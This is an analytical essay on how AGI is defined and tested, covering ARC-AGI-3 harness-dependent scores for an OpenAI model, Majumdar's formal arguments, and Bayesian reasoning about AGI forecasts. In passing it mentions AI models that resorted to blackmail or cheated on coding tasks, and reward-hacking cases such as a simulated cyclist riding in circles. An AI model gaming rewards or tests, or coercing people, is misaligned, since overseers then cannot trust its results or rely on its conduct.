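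In 2023, Morris and other DeepMind researchers proposed levels of AGI to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. 吴 (2026) explains in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that the researchers grade a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers, and treat autonomy separately. An "emerging" AGI does about as well as an unskilled person. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median adult with the relevant skill on most of a wide range of mental tasks. "Expert" and "virtuoso" systems match the top 10 percent and the top 1 percent of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Morris and her colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as emerging AGI.

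On this scale, calling a new model AGI means little, since a chatbot from 2023 already qualifies at the lowest level. Calling it *competent* AGI is a stronger claim, which would be false if the median skilled adult outperformed the model on most of the tasks. However, the 2023 proposal did not list the tasks.

In March 2026 DeepMind published a framework that divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. Evaluators would give the same unpublished questions to an AI and to representative samples of people, then report where the AI falls within the human range. DeepMind and the competition site Kaggle offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that existing tests cover worst. The framework produces a profile of strengths and weaknesses, so anyone who wants to use it for a forecast has to add a pass mark.

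### Learning on the spot

François Chollet objects that benchmarks measure skill. In 2019 he proposed measuring instead how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs his tests, takes the same approach in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

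ARC-AGI-3, the third generation of the tests, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Before the launch, ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. People can solve all the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, and an AI that needs more actions has learned less efficiently.

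A system that can't solve these games isn't AGI by this definition, because it lacks a skill that ordinary people can pick up. But a system could solve all of them and still be unable to learn to negotiate a contract, which is why ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". ARC Prize replaces its tests as AI masters them but keeps the same definition.

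The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question about when the first general AI system will be announced. To count, a single system must meet all four of its criteria. It has to hold a two-hour conversation, with pictures and sound, without expert judges being able to tell it from a person. It must also assemble a model car from a kit, average at least 90 percent on a broad multiple-choice exam with no subject below 75 percent, and solve at least 90 percent of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. An AI that proves famous theorems but can't assemble the car would therefore not count as general. A system that meets all four criteria may still do very badly at tasks Metaculus didn't list.

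### What a pass leaves open

The oldest test of this kind gives a clear answer by setting aside the question of what intelligence is. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that Alan Turing, writing in 1950, thought the word "intelligent" too poorly defined to argue about and proposed calling a machine intelligent if people couldn't tell its conversation from a human's. The interviewer remarks that AI has obviously been able to talk like a human for a long time. There was no upheaval when it first did so, and the date would be hard to name.

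When computers beat the world chess champion, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and mastered Go, people briefly thought each time that general intelligence must be close. The machines had done what people set them to do, but winning at chess didn't require the abilities that would have made a machine useful in an office or a hospital.

Test designers tend to choose tasks with fixed rules and answers that a computer can mark, but much paid work has neither. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games have predictable mechanics and closed-ended goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Companies also learn what scores well on the popular tests and can train their models accordingly.

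A definition based on economic effects has the opposite problem. It captures what people care about, but we can tell whether it has been met only after those effects have occurred. A forecaster can get some of the benefits of both kinds of definition by making a separate prediction about how test results will translate into economic effects. For example, someone might predict that an AI will score 100 percent on the ten-ability test by 2029, and that within five years of that date AI will do half of today's paid office work. If the AI passed the test but people kept doing the work, the forecaster would have been right about the technology and wrong about its effects.

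### General relative to what?

In January 2026 Angshul Majumdar argued in *The Relativity of AGI* that no system can be AGI in an absolute sense. Majumdar writes the claim that a system is AGI as

AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*).

Here *A* is the system, *T* is a set of tasks, *μ* gives the probability of each task coming up, *Π* is how performance is scored, and *B* is a budget of computing, memory, time and tools. The system must meet nine conditions, including breadth, robustness and the ability to transfer what it learns. For breadth, it must reach a pass mark on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − *δ*. If *δ* is 5 percent, it may fail one task in twenty.

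Majumdar's first theorem is that the same system can be AGI for one mix of tasks but not for another. The proof uses one task the system does well and another it does badly. The system passes if only the first task comes up and fails if only the second does. So the claim that a system is AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies the mix of tasks.

This is right, but nobody would accept a single task as a test of generality. The theorem doesn't establish how much the verdict would vary among the lists of tasks that sensible people might propose. Whether someone is tall also depends on the comparison group, yet a seven-foot person is tall in nearly any group. If the tests from Hendrycks's group, DeepMind and Metaculus all gave the same verdict on a system, it would matter much less that generality is relative.

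Majumdar also states that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system stop being AGI, but the proof doesn't establish this. It requires shifting more than *δ* of the probability onto a task that the system fails. If a system is allowed to fail 5 percent of the time and actually fails 1 percent, no shift of less than 4 percentage points can make it fail the breadth condition. The theorem on robustness has a similar flaw, because its proof works only if the system is allowed no failures. A system that passes comfortably can therefore remain AGI through modest changes in the tasks.

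### Can a computer certify AGI?

Majumdar proves that no computable procedure can certify AGI, where certifying means reading the code of an arbitrary system and always answering correctly whether it is AGI. The proof relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no program can correctly answer a given question about the behaviour of every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

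No program can correctly determine whether every given system is an AGI, because such a program could be used to solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. Suppose someone had a perfect AGI certifier and wanted to know whether some program *P* ever stops. They could write a system that runs *P* and, if *P* finishes, then behaves exactly like a known AGI. If *P* stops, this system is an AGI, and if *P* runs forever, the system never does anything else. The certifier's answer would therefore reveal whether *P* stops.

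Majumdar's proof applies a theorem about programs without time limits to systems that have them. Real evaluations set time limits, and so does Majumdar's own definition, through the budget *B*. If a system gets an hour for each task, an evaluator can check what it has done after an hour. A system that is still running *P* by then has failed, whether or not *P* would have stopped the next day. An evaluator can therefore reach a verdict on a finite list of tasks with a time limit by running the system on every task and marking the results. If the results vary by chance, the evaluator can repeat the runs.

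The certifier also has to be right about every possible program, including ones designed to confuse it, whereas deciding whether Astra is AGI takes a verdict on only one system. Engineers find bugs in particular programs every day, even though no program can find every bug in all software.

If the list is too long to run in full, evaluators can draw a random sample. A system with a true success rate of 99 percent or lower would have at most a 4.9 percent chance of passing 300 randomly drawn tasks, since 0.99^300 is about 0.049. Sampling can reliably distinguish a system that fails 1 percent of tasks from one that fails 10 percent, but not one that fails 4.99 percent from one that fails 5.01 percent. Refuting a claim can be easier still, because under Legg's definition it takes only one cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out finding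 such a task.

Majumdar concludes that a date for AGI has no formal meaning unless the forecaster specifies the tasks and the method of evaluation. This is a sound demand for resolution criteria. Majumdar also concludes that recursive self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it depends on an AI certifying that its successor is AGI, but few real proposals depend on that. A company that uses AI to build better AI only has to check whether the new model does better on its tests, and Majumdar accepts that a system can keep improving in this way.

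### Two announcements without a definition

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that the company was not officially calling the model AGI, although Brockman personally thought "we're there". Brockman told reporters that in a couple of years people will look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, Information Age, 2026).

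Brockman was vaguer in the Stratechery interview, which took place before the announcement. OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but he admitted that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that Astra, its predecessor or its successor would cross "most people's AGI threshold". Finding something that Astra can't do would not refute this, because its successor might cross the threshold instead. A poll could test the claim, but Brockman did not propose one.

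Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was more definite. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived" and credited Astra. According to TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Huang mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more would follow. He was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. These circumstances don't make the claim false, as TNW notes, but they are a good reason to ask what Huang meant by AGI. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

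Huang had announced AGI before, saying in March that it had "already been achieved" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). Two years earlier, according to 吴, he had said that AGI might be about five years away if it meant passing nearly every exam that people take. If AGI already existed in March, it can't have arrived with Astra in September, unless Huang meant something different by the word.

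The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. TNW reported that Brockman did use one of OpenAI's definitions, "systems generally smarter than humans". That phrase doesn't specify a test. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in comments to Information Age which humans it refers to, what the systems are smarter at, and what tools they may use. Even Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

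### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 provided the most impressive evidence for the claim. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's score as 99.9 percent. ARC Prize published both that figure and a score of 62.7 percent for the same model.

The scores differ because ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, which determines what the model can remember and which tools it can use. The standard harness treats every company's models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other one, the "provider adapter", uses features that OpenAI built for its models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did before it acted:

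| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The best run with the adapter also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

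TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the standard harness. OpenAI's launch announcement put the two figures side by side and explained in a footnote that OpenAI had changed two settings for Astra. In a like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8 percent, which is still a very large gain.

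There is a good case for either score. People who play these games don't forget their reasoning after every move, and any developer can use the features in OpenAI's adapter, so 99.9 percent may better reflect what customers get. But the standard harness tests all models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions, though it now reports both scores. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent but cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If solving these games with the right software is enough for a model to count as AGI, Opus 5 could count too.

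With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected before launching the test that AI would need far more exploration than people, even in games the AI solved. That clear prediction about what separates AI from people was wrong for Astra.

Whether Astra learns "as efficiently as a human" also depends on how one measures efficiency. Astra was more efficient than people by number of actions, but almost certainly not by cost. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, so the cost of Astra's best run would have paid for nearly 1,500 attempts.

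ARC Prize called Astra a step change but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there wasn't enough evidence to call it AGI yet, according to TNW. ARC Prize is now considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation.

Some of OpenAI's other figures changed after publication. According to TNW, a Fortune reporter compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found five altered metrics. The rate at which Astra made things up on one internal test went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI thought the changes were less sinister, because scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. Some of the changes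 also favoured Anthropic's models.

Neither explanation removes the need to fix the conditions in advance. Someone who predicts that an AI will solve ARC-AGI-3 by a certain date should specify the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and the maximum cost. Otherwise the same run can count as a success or a failure, depending on who reports it.

### What outsiders concluded

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of general intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems. He said there will probably never be a single test of all of it. He was also confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This claim is easy to test by looking for such things, which would be a small version of the search that Legg asks his testing team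 to make.

Johnson did not believe that Astra was AGI, because there was no stable definition to judge it against. But without a definition, the claim that Astra is not AGI is as hard to test as the claim that it is, so the lack of one is a reason to withhold judgement rather than to answer no.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as writing that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed to ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet. According to AGI Society, the two agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-calibre book and making a Nobel-calibre discovery, which hardly any humans can do. Forrester objects that several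 of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI. Marcus had also helped write the definition from Hendrycks's group, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult.

Forrester, a consultancy, concluded that AGI had arrived. Unlike Huang, it had written down its criteria beforehand, in August 2025. It defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning, collaborating and building tools, and predicted that the first stage, "competent" AGI, would come between 2026 and 2030.

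The criteria are weak, though. Forrester's first stage requires only that software work effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", while its general definition requires software that acts autonomously across domains. A system can therefore reach the first stage of AGI without meeting Forrester's definition of it. Forrester also concedes that Astra loses what it learns during a session when the session ends, and that its ability to collaborate is limited.

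AGI Society compared Astra with many tests that researchers have proposed. These include the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the employment test, in which an AI must do the jobs that people do for pay. For Turing's imitation game, and for a test of whether a machine can create something that its designers can't explain, the comparison table cites evidence only from earlier GPT models. Some of the proposed abilities had not been tested directly in Astra.

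AGI Society also warns against adding together what different systems can do. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations appeared within days of the two announcements, but it came from an unreleased model more capable than Astra. Astra only helped formalise and verify the proof, so it is not evidence that Astra could have found it.

### Which definitions Astra meets

The table compares Astra with the main definitions of AGI. "No verdict" means that no published result settles the question.

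| Definition or test | Verdict on Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Emerging" on DeepMind's levels | Met | ChatGPT qualified in 2023 |
| "Competent" AGI, by the August 2025 criteria | Met, barely | The consultancy that wrote the criteria was also the judge |
| ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's adapter | Passed | 99.9%, but a pass isn't proof of AGI |
| ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness | Failed | 62.7% |
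| OpenAI's charter, if AI must already do most work | Failed | People still do most paid work |
| AI that could survive without people | Failed | People still run the mines, chip factories and power stations |
| Sudden change in the world economy | Failed | Growth remains ordinary |
| OpenAI's charter, if AI need only be *able* to do most work | No verdict | Nobody has tried Astra in a random sample of jobs |
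| Legg's minimal AGI | No verdict | It needs the full set of tasks and a testing team |
| Ten-ability score | No verdict | The published scores are for GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| "Competent" on DeepMind's levels | No verdict | It needs a broad comparison with skilled adults |
| Metaculus's criteria | No verdict | It would have to build the model car, among other things |
| AI that builds its own successor | No verdict | Models helped to supervise Astra's training, which falls far short of doing all the work |

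Several of the missing verdicts would be fairly easy to obtain. Tests for the ten abilities already exist, and Astra would probably lose marks for long-term memory if it forgets what it learned after each session. Other launch results don't settle much. OpenAI reported 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, but 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam, which tests complex professional tasks, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which tests office workflows. Many people would also fail some of these tasks, so the low scores don't show that Astra falls below what people can typically do.

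Comparing Astra with other models raises a bigger problem for the claim that AGI arrived with it. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, OpenAI's own table lists Astra at 61.2, its predecessor Sol at 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. If broad ability makes a system AGI, a threshold on this index that Astra passes and Sol fails would have to fall in the 0.3 points between them, and Fable 5.1 would pass it too. Someone could reply that Astra's skill at using computers or learning new games matters more than the average, but they would then need to say which of these skills define AGI and what score is high enough.

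Three days after Huang's post, Roytburg (2026) tried to explain in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* why investors had reacted calmly to the news. They may have doubted Huang, or share prices may already have reflected the progress Astra represents. Investors may also have cared more about how much Astra could earn than about whether to call it AGI.

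## Whether rapid change and its absence can both count as confirmation

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it disappointed many people who expected AGI soon. Astra, thirteen months later, was a much bigger step. Critics say neither launch could have weakened the belief in AGI, because believers take rapid progress as proof that AGI is near, but dismiss slow progress or even take it as a sign that a sudden jump is coming. If the critics are right, a precise definition of AGI won't make claims about it testable, because the people making those claims will explain away whatever happens.

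### Two versions of the charge

In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (MIT Technology Review, 2025), the journalist Will Douglas Heaven compares belief in AGI to belief in a conspiracy. He writes that a conspiracy theory needs a scheme "flexible enough to sustain belief even when things don't work out as planned". He argues that AGI has this flexibility because people don't agree on what it is, nobody knows how to build it, and forecasters lose nothing when a deadline passes.

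Heaven's main example is GPT-5. *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* describes the model as slightly better than earlier ones in some uses and worse in others, and reports that more than 4,000 users signed a petition to get an older model back. According to Heaven, believers "pushed out their predictions for how soon AGI would come" instead of concluding that AGI is unattainable, or at least that large language models won't lead to it. He concludes that nobody can debunk an idea that keeps changing like this, though he grants that the believers may be right.

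Heaven also spoke to Jeremy Cohen, a researcher who once studied People Unlimited, an Arizona community whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, including two of the founders, the others decided the dead must have done something wrong, so no death could count against the belief.

The comparison with irrational belief has lasted. The French writer Guillaud (2025) retold Heaven's argument in *Intelligence artificielle générale*, under a headline about the tech industry's conspiratorial delusion. Two weeks after the Astra launch, Maréchal's *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026) dismissed as hype the claim that the industry is about to create AGI, a claim central to SpaceX's pitch to investors.

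The other version comes from three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticise a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs trained with anything like today's methods will have alien preferences, and will kill everyone once they are powerful enough. The reply to them runs roughly as follows:

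1. The book is about the results of existing training methods, so existing models should provide evidence for or against it.
2. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the friendly behaviour of these models, because companies trained them to seem friendly.
3. They do cite bad behaviour as support, such as models that resorted to blackmail or cheated on coding tasks.
4. They offer no prediction about present-day models that could turn out wrong.
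5. Their theory is therefore "functionally unfalsifiable".

This argument is about what AIs want and has little to do with definitions of AGI, since an AI could meet all of them and still be friendly. But the charge has the same form as Heaven's, and one piece of mathematics helps to assess both.

### What probability theory rules out

Let H be a hypothesis, such as "AGI will exist by 2035", and let E be a possible observation, such as fast progress over the next two years by some agreed measure. P(H) is the probability of H today, and P(H | E) is its probability once E has happened. H can be true together with E or without it, so

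P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

If fast progress would make someone more confident of H, slow progress must make them less confident. Their current probability of H is an average of the probabilities they would hold after each outcome, weighted by P(E) and P(not E), which add up to 1. An average can't be lower than all the numbers that go into it. Yudkowsky named this rule *conservation of expected evidence* in 2007. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* notes that it is also known as the law of total expectation.

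Yudkowsky's example came from the Second World War. Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, suspected Japanese Americans of planning sabotage, and he took the absence of any sabotage as an especially ominous sign. But if the absence of sabotage was evidence of a plot, then sabotage would have been evidence against one, and Warren surely didn't believe that.

Suppose someone gives H a probability of 50 percent. They think fast progress is 80 percent likely if H is true and 30 percent likely if H is false. In a hundred equally likely futures, the numbers are:

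| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is true | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| H is false | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

H is true in 40 of the 55 futures with fast progress and in 10 of the 45 with slow progress. Its probability is therefore 73 percent after fast progress and 22 percent after slow progress. The average of the two, weighted by 55 and 45 percent, is 50 percent, the same as the probability of H before the pace of progress is known.

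Suppose this person would raise their estimate to 73 percent after fast progress and to 60 percent after slow progress. The weighted average is 67 percent. Anyone who expects their later estimate to average 67 percent should give that estimate today.

The sizes of the changes also have to balance. In the example, fast progress adds about 23 points and slow progress subtracts about 28, because slow progress is a little less likely. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the next model will be a great leap must lose nine times as much confidence if it disappoints as they would gain if it succeeds. The people who were surest that GPT-5 would be a great leap therefore had the most to reconsider.

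Someone can obey the rule and still hardly respond to evidence. If they think fast progress is 80 percent likely when H is true and 75 percent likely when it is false, they will move from 50 percent to only 52 after fast progress and to 44 after slow progress. This is consistent, but they can't cite fast progress as strong support for H, because they have already said that it would probably happen even if H were false.

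Believers may also treat slow progress differently depending on its cause. Two slow years would be weak evidence about whether AGI is possible if a war had cut off the supply of chips, but much stronger evidence if companies had tripled their spending. Drawing this distinction is reasonable if believers do it beforehand, but it is suspicious if they look for a special cause after every disappointment and never after a success.

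### When the date slips

Forecasters often have to move a forecast to a later date to keep their probabilities consistent, even though doing so looks like an excuse. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 30 percent between 2028 and 2030, 30 percent after 2030, and 20 percent never. If 2027 ends without AGI, the remaining three possibilities add up to only 80 percent, so the forecaster divides each by 0.8 to bring the total back to 100 percent.

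| AGI arrives | Today | If there is none by the end of 2027 | If there is none by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 20% | | |
| 2028 to 2030 | 30% | 37.5% | |
| After 2030 | 30% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Never | 20% | 25% | 40% |

Today this forecaster gives even odds of AGI by the end of 2030 and a 20 percent chance that it never arrives. If 2027 ends without AGI, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 falls to 37.5 percent, so the even-odds date has to move past 2030. The chance of "never" also has to rise, to 25 percent after 2027 and to 40 percent if 2030 ends without AGI. A forecaster who keeps moving the date but leaves "never" at 20 percent is ignoring AGI's failure to arrive, unless other news in the meantime made AGI look more likely.

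A predicted date can recede indefinitely even if the forecaster is honest. In a comment on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2017), a reader imagines rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is twenty rolls at the start and still twenty more after every failure, so a forecaster who keeps saying "twenty more" is right to do so.

That assumes the die has a 1 on it. If there was a 20 percent chance at the start that it had no 1, that probability rises to about 41 percent after twenty failures and 76 percent after fifty, even though the expected wait on a die with a 1 stays the same.

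Heaven's account of GPT-5 doesn't show that believers counted both outcomes in their favour. If they moved their predicted dates for AGI back, they correctly treated the disappointment as evidence against its early arrival. To show that they counted both outcomes in their favour, we would need to know whether they also became more doubtful that AGI will ever come and that language models will lead to it. Heaven gives no figures for either, so we can't tell whether they changed their minds too little, too much or by the right amount.

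The charge does hold for a practice that an unnamed AI executive described to MIT Technology Review. The executive said AGI always needs to be six months to a year away, because a company that put it further off couldn't recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street, and if it were nearly here there would be no point. Because that date is chosen for its effect on recruits rather than as a forecast, neither slow nor fast progress will change it.

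### Different believers, different theories

Believers in powerful AI disagree about what will happen before it arrives, though critics often write as if they all held one theory. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy visibly before anyone built an incredibly intelligent system, while Yudkowsky expected more or less ordinary growth until that point. Christiano can therefore claim some support if growth takes off next year, and Yudkowsky can if it doesn't. Someone who follows the debate casually will hear believers claim support from either outcome, even though neither man claims it from both.

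Any group whose members disagree is likely to include somebody who was right. The group is at fault if it takes credit for that success and forgets the members who were wrong, which is a good reason to record predictions under the names of the people who made them.

When Goertzel told Heaven that "you can't prove it's not true", he was talking about the idea that large language models could become human-level AGI. Heaven took the remark as typical of the whole belief in AGI, which mixes up two theories. Goertzel doubts the idea about language models and expects AGI to come some other way. A disappointing language model mildly supports his doubt and is little evidence for or against his expectation, so the charge fails in his case. It would succeed if he also dismissed the failure of every other approach.

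The same standard applies to sceptics. *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* notes that Gary Marcus had predicted GPT-5's lukewarm reception, and he deserves credit for that. But if modest gains in 2025 supported the view that language models were running out of room to improve, then Astra's large like-for-like gain over its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 has to count against that view.

When Heaven suggested that AGI sounded like an article of faith, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, called this "completely backwards". He thought the real article of faith was the belief that AGI won't happen. Krueger expects AGI in perhaps five years but admits that no one knows for sure. His forecast could at least be proved wrong. If 2030 ends without AGI, he should make the kind of adjustment shown in the table above.

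### When an outcome is merely compatible

A theory is compatible with an outcome if it doesn't rule the outcome out. The outcome supports the theory only if it was more likely under that theory than under its rivals. People on both sides of the AGI debate treat outcomes that are merely compatible with their theories as support for them.

*The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others who were still worried about AI after GPT-5. They worry about what will happen if companies build AI much more capable than people, and one weak product is better evidence about when that might happen than about what would follow, so their persistence need not be stubbornness. They would be counting both rapid progress and its absence as confirmation only if they also treated GPT-5's weakness as evidence for their view.

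Goertzel comes closer to that mistake. When Heaven asked why people doubt AGI, he answered that before every major technical achievement, from flight to electrical power, wise pundits had explained why it would never happen. That may well be true, but pundits also correctly explained why perpetual-motion machines would never work. Since experts have doubted both projects that succeeded and projects that failed, their doubts about AGI are no evidence that it is coming.

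People can also give a theory too much credit for correct predictions. On an Effective Altruism Forum repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, a commenter objected to praise they had seen for Yudkowsky's predictions of how modern AI would misbehave, saying researchers had known for years that AIs exploit badly designed rewards. In a 1998 experiment, programmers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track learned to shuffle back and forth along one straight stretch. Anyone who knew this work would have expected similar behaviour from later AIs, so further examples don't favour Yudkowsky's theory over more optimistic ones.

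### Theories that predict quiet

Some theories predict little change before a sudden jump. An uneventful decade can make people who hold such a theory more confident in it, but conservation of expected evidence limits how much.

Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance to sudden AGI later this century, 40 percent to gradual AGI and 30 percent to no AGI this century. To exclude the effect of postponed predictions, assume everyone agrees that AGI won't arrive in the next ten years. Suppose also that the chance of those ten years passing without rapid change is 90 percent if AGI will be sudden, 30 percent if it will be gradual, and 90 percent if it won't arrive this century.

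| | Today | After a quiet decade | After an eventful decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden AGI | 30% | 41% | 9% |
| Gradual AGI | 40% | 18% | 82% |
| No AGI this century | 30% | 41% | 9% |

The quiet decade raises the probability of sudden AGI, but it raises the probability of no AGI just as much. Belief in AGI of either kind falls from 70 to 59 percent. An eventful decade would have raised it to 91 percent while nearly ruling out sudden AGI. The quiet therefore supports a sudden jump over Christiano's view, but not over the view that AGI isn't coming.

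Warren may have confused two such comparisons. If there were saboteurs, the lack of small, scattered attacks suggested that they were organised and waiting. But it also suggested that there were no saboteurs, and he should have taken that explanation more seriously.

### The missing fire alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay is a test case because he seems to say in it that people should expect to see nothing alarming before AGI arrives. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time. Students seated with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent of the time, and five of eight groups of three real students did nothing even when they began to cough. Yudkowsky thinks people hold back for fear of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm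 helps more by letting everyone know it is acceptable to leave than by proving that there is a fire.

He argues that AGI will have no such alarm. Grace (2021) restates the claim as a prediction that no development in AI will make it common knowledge that worrying about AGI is acceptable rather than embarrassing. Grace doubts that people normally wait for a single such signal. They tend to respond to dangers gradually, as evidence accumulates and discussion spreads.

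Yudkowsky supports his prediction with examples from history. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. Yudkowsky argues that until shortly before a breakthrough, even the people who will make it don't know how, and that "everything looks the same to you" whether it is close or decades off.

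Taken literally, that remark means that the quiet is not evidence about how near AGI is, and Yudkowsky does not use it as evidence for AGI. He points out that hearing people say "fifty years" is not a sure sign of an imminent breakthrough, since they were already saying it sixty years before he wrote. He also does not count every outcome as support, since he says that another AI winter, a period in which interest and funding collapse, would be a sign that AGI will take longer. His main conclusion is that people who postpone work on AI safety until there is an unmistakable sign will wait too long.

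So the essay doesn't count both rapid change and its absence as confirmation, but its prediction that experts will go on disagreeing is hard to test. The prediction would be false if nearly everyone agreed that AGI was coming and AGI then arrived five years later. Nobody can check this until AGI exists. The dispute over Astra fits the prediction, but it is equally consistent with Astra being nowhere near AGI.

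Yudkowsky's response to some scientists is easier to check. They had written that they would believe AGI was imminent when an AI impressed them with how smart it was compared with a person. Yudkowsky thought this meant waiting until AGI already existed, and he described their sign as an AI "seeming pretty smart in interaction and conversation". A later commenter said ChatGPT seems pretty smart in conversation and asked whether it was AGI. People who agree with Agüera y Arcas can say yes. For everyone else, the sign came years before AGI, and Yudkowsky was wrong to equate the two.

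The essay also contains a good test for the other side. At a conference where most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that no robot would unload a dishwasher without breaking the dishes. The other chose Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. AI was getting 50 to 60 percent of these right, and the panellist was confident it wouldn't reach 80 or 90. Within months a new method got about 70 percent, so the prediction still held when Yudkowsky wrote the essay, with a year to go.

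He took the silence to mean that the panel had no real model behind its confidence about the longer term. That seems a little harsh, since one can doubt that AI will reach a distant goal by a given date without knowing what it will do in the near term. But his question is useful, and it works just as well on believers if one asks them for the most modest thing they are very confident AI *will* do within two years.

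Yudkowsky gives another reason why milestones are such weak evidence. Nobody knows how much intelligence a task requires before an AI succeeds at it, and the first impressive tasks that AI masters will tend to be ones whose difficulty people had overestimated. He thinks chess was one of these. He learned more about AI from the Go victories of DeepMind's program AlphaGo, because its methods were more general.

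This is a sensible correction, but sceptics can easily abuse it. If someone cites an AI's failure at a task as evidence that AGI is far away, its later success must count as some evidence against that claim. Anyone who decides after each success that the task was never a good test is doing what Heaven accuses the believers of doing.

### Cookies and conversations

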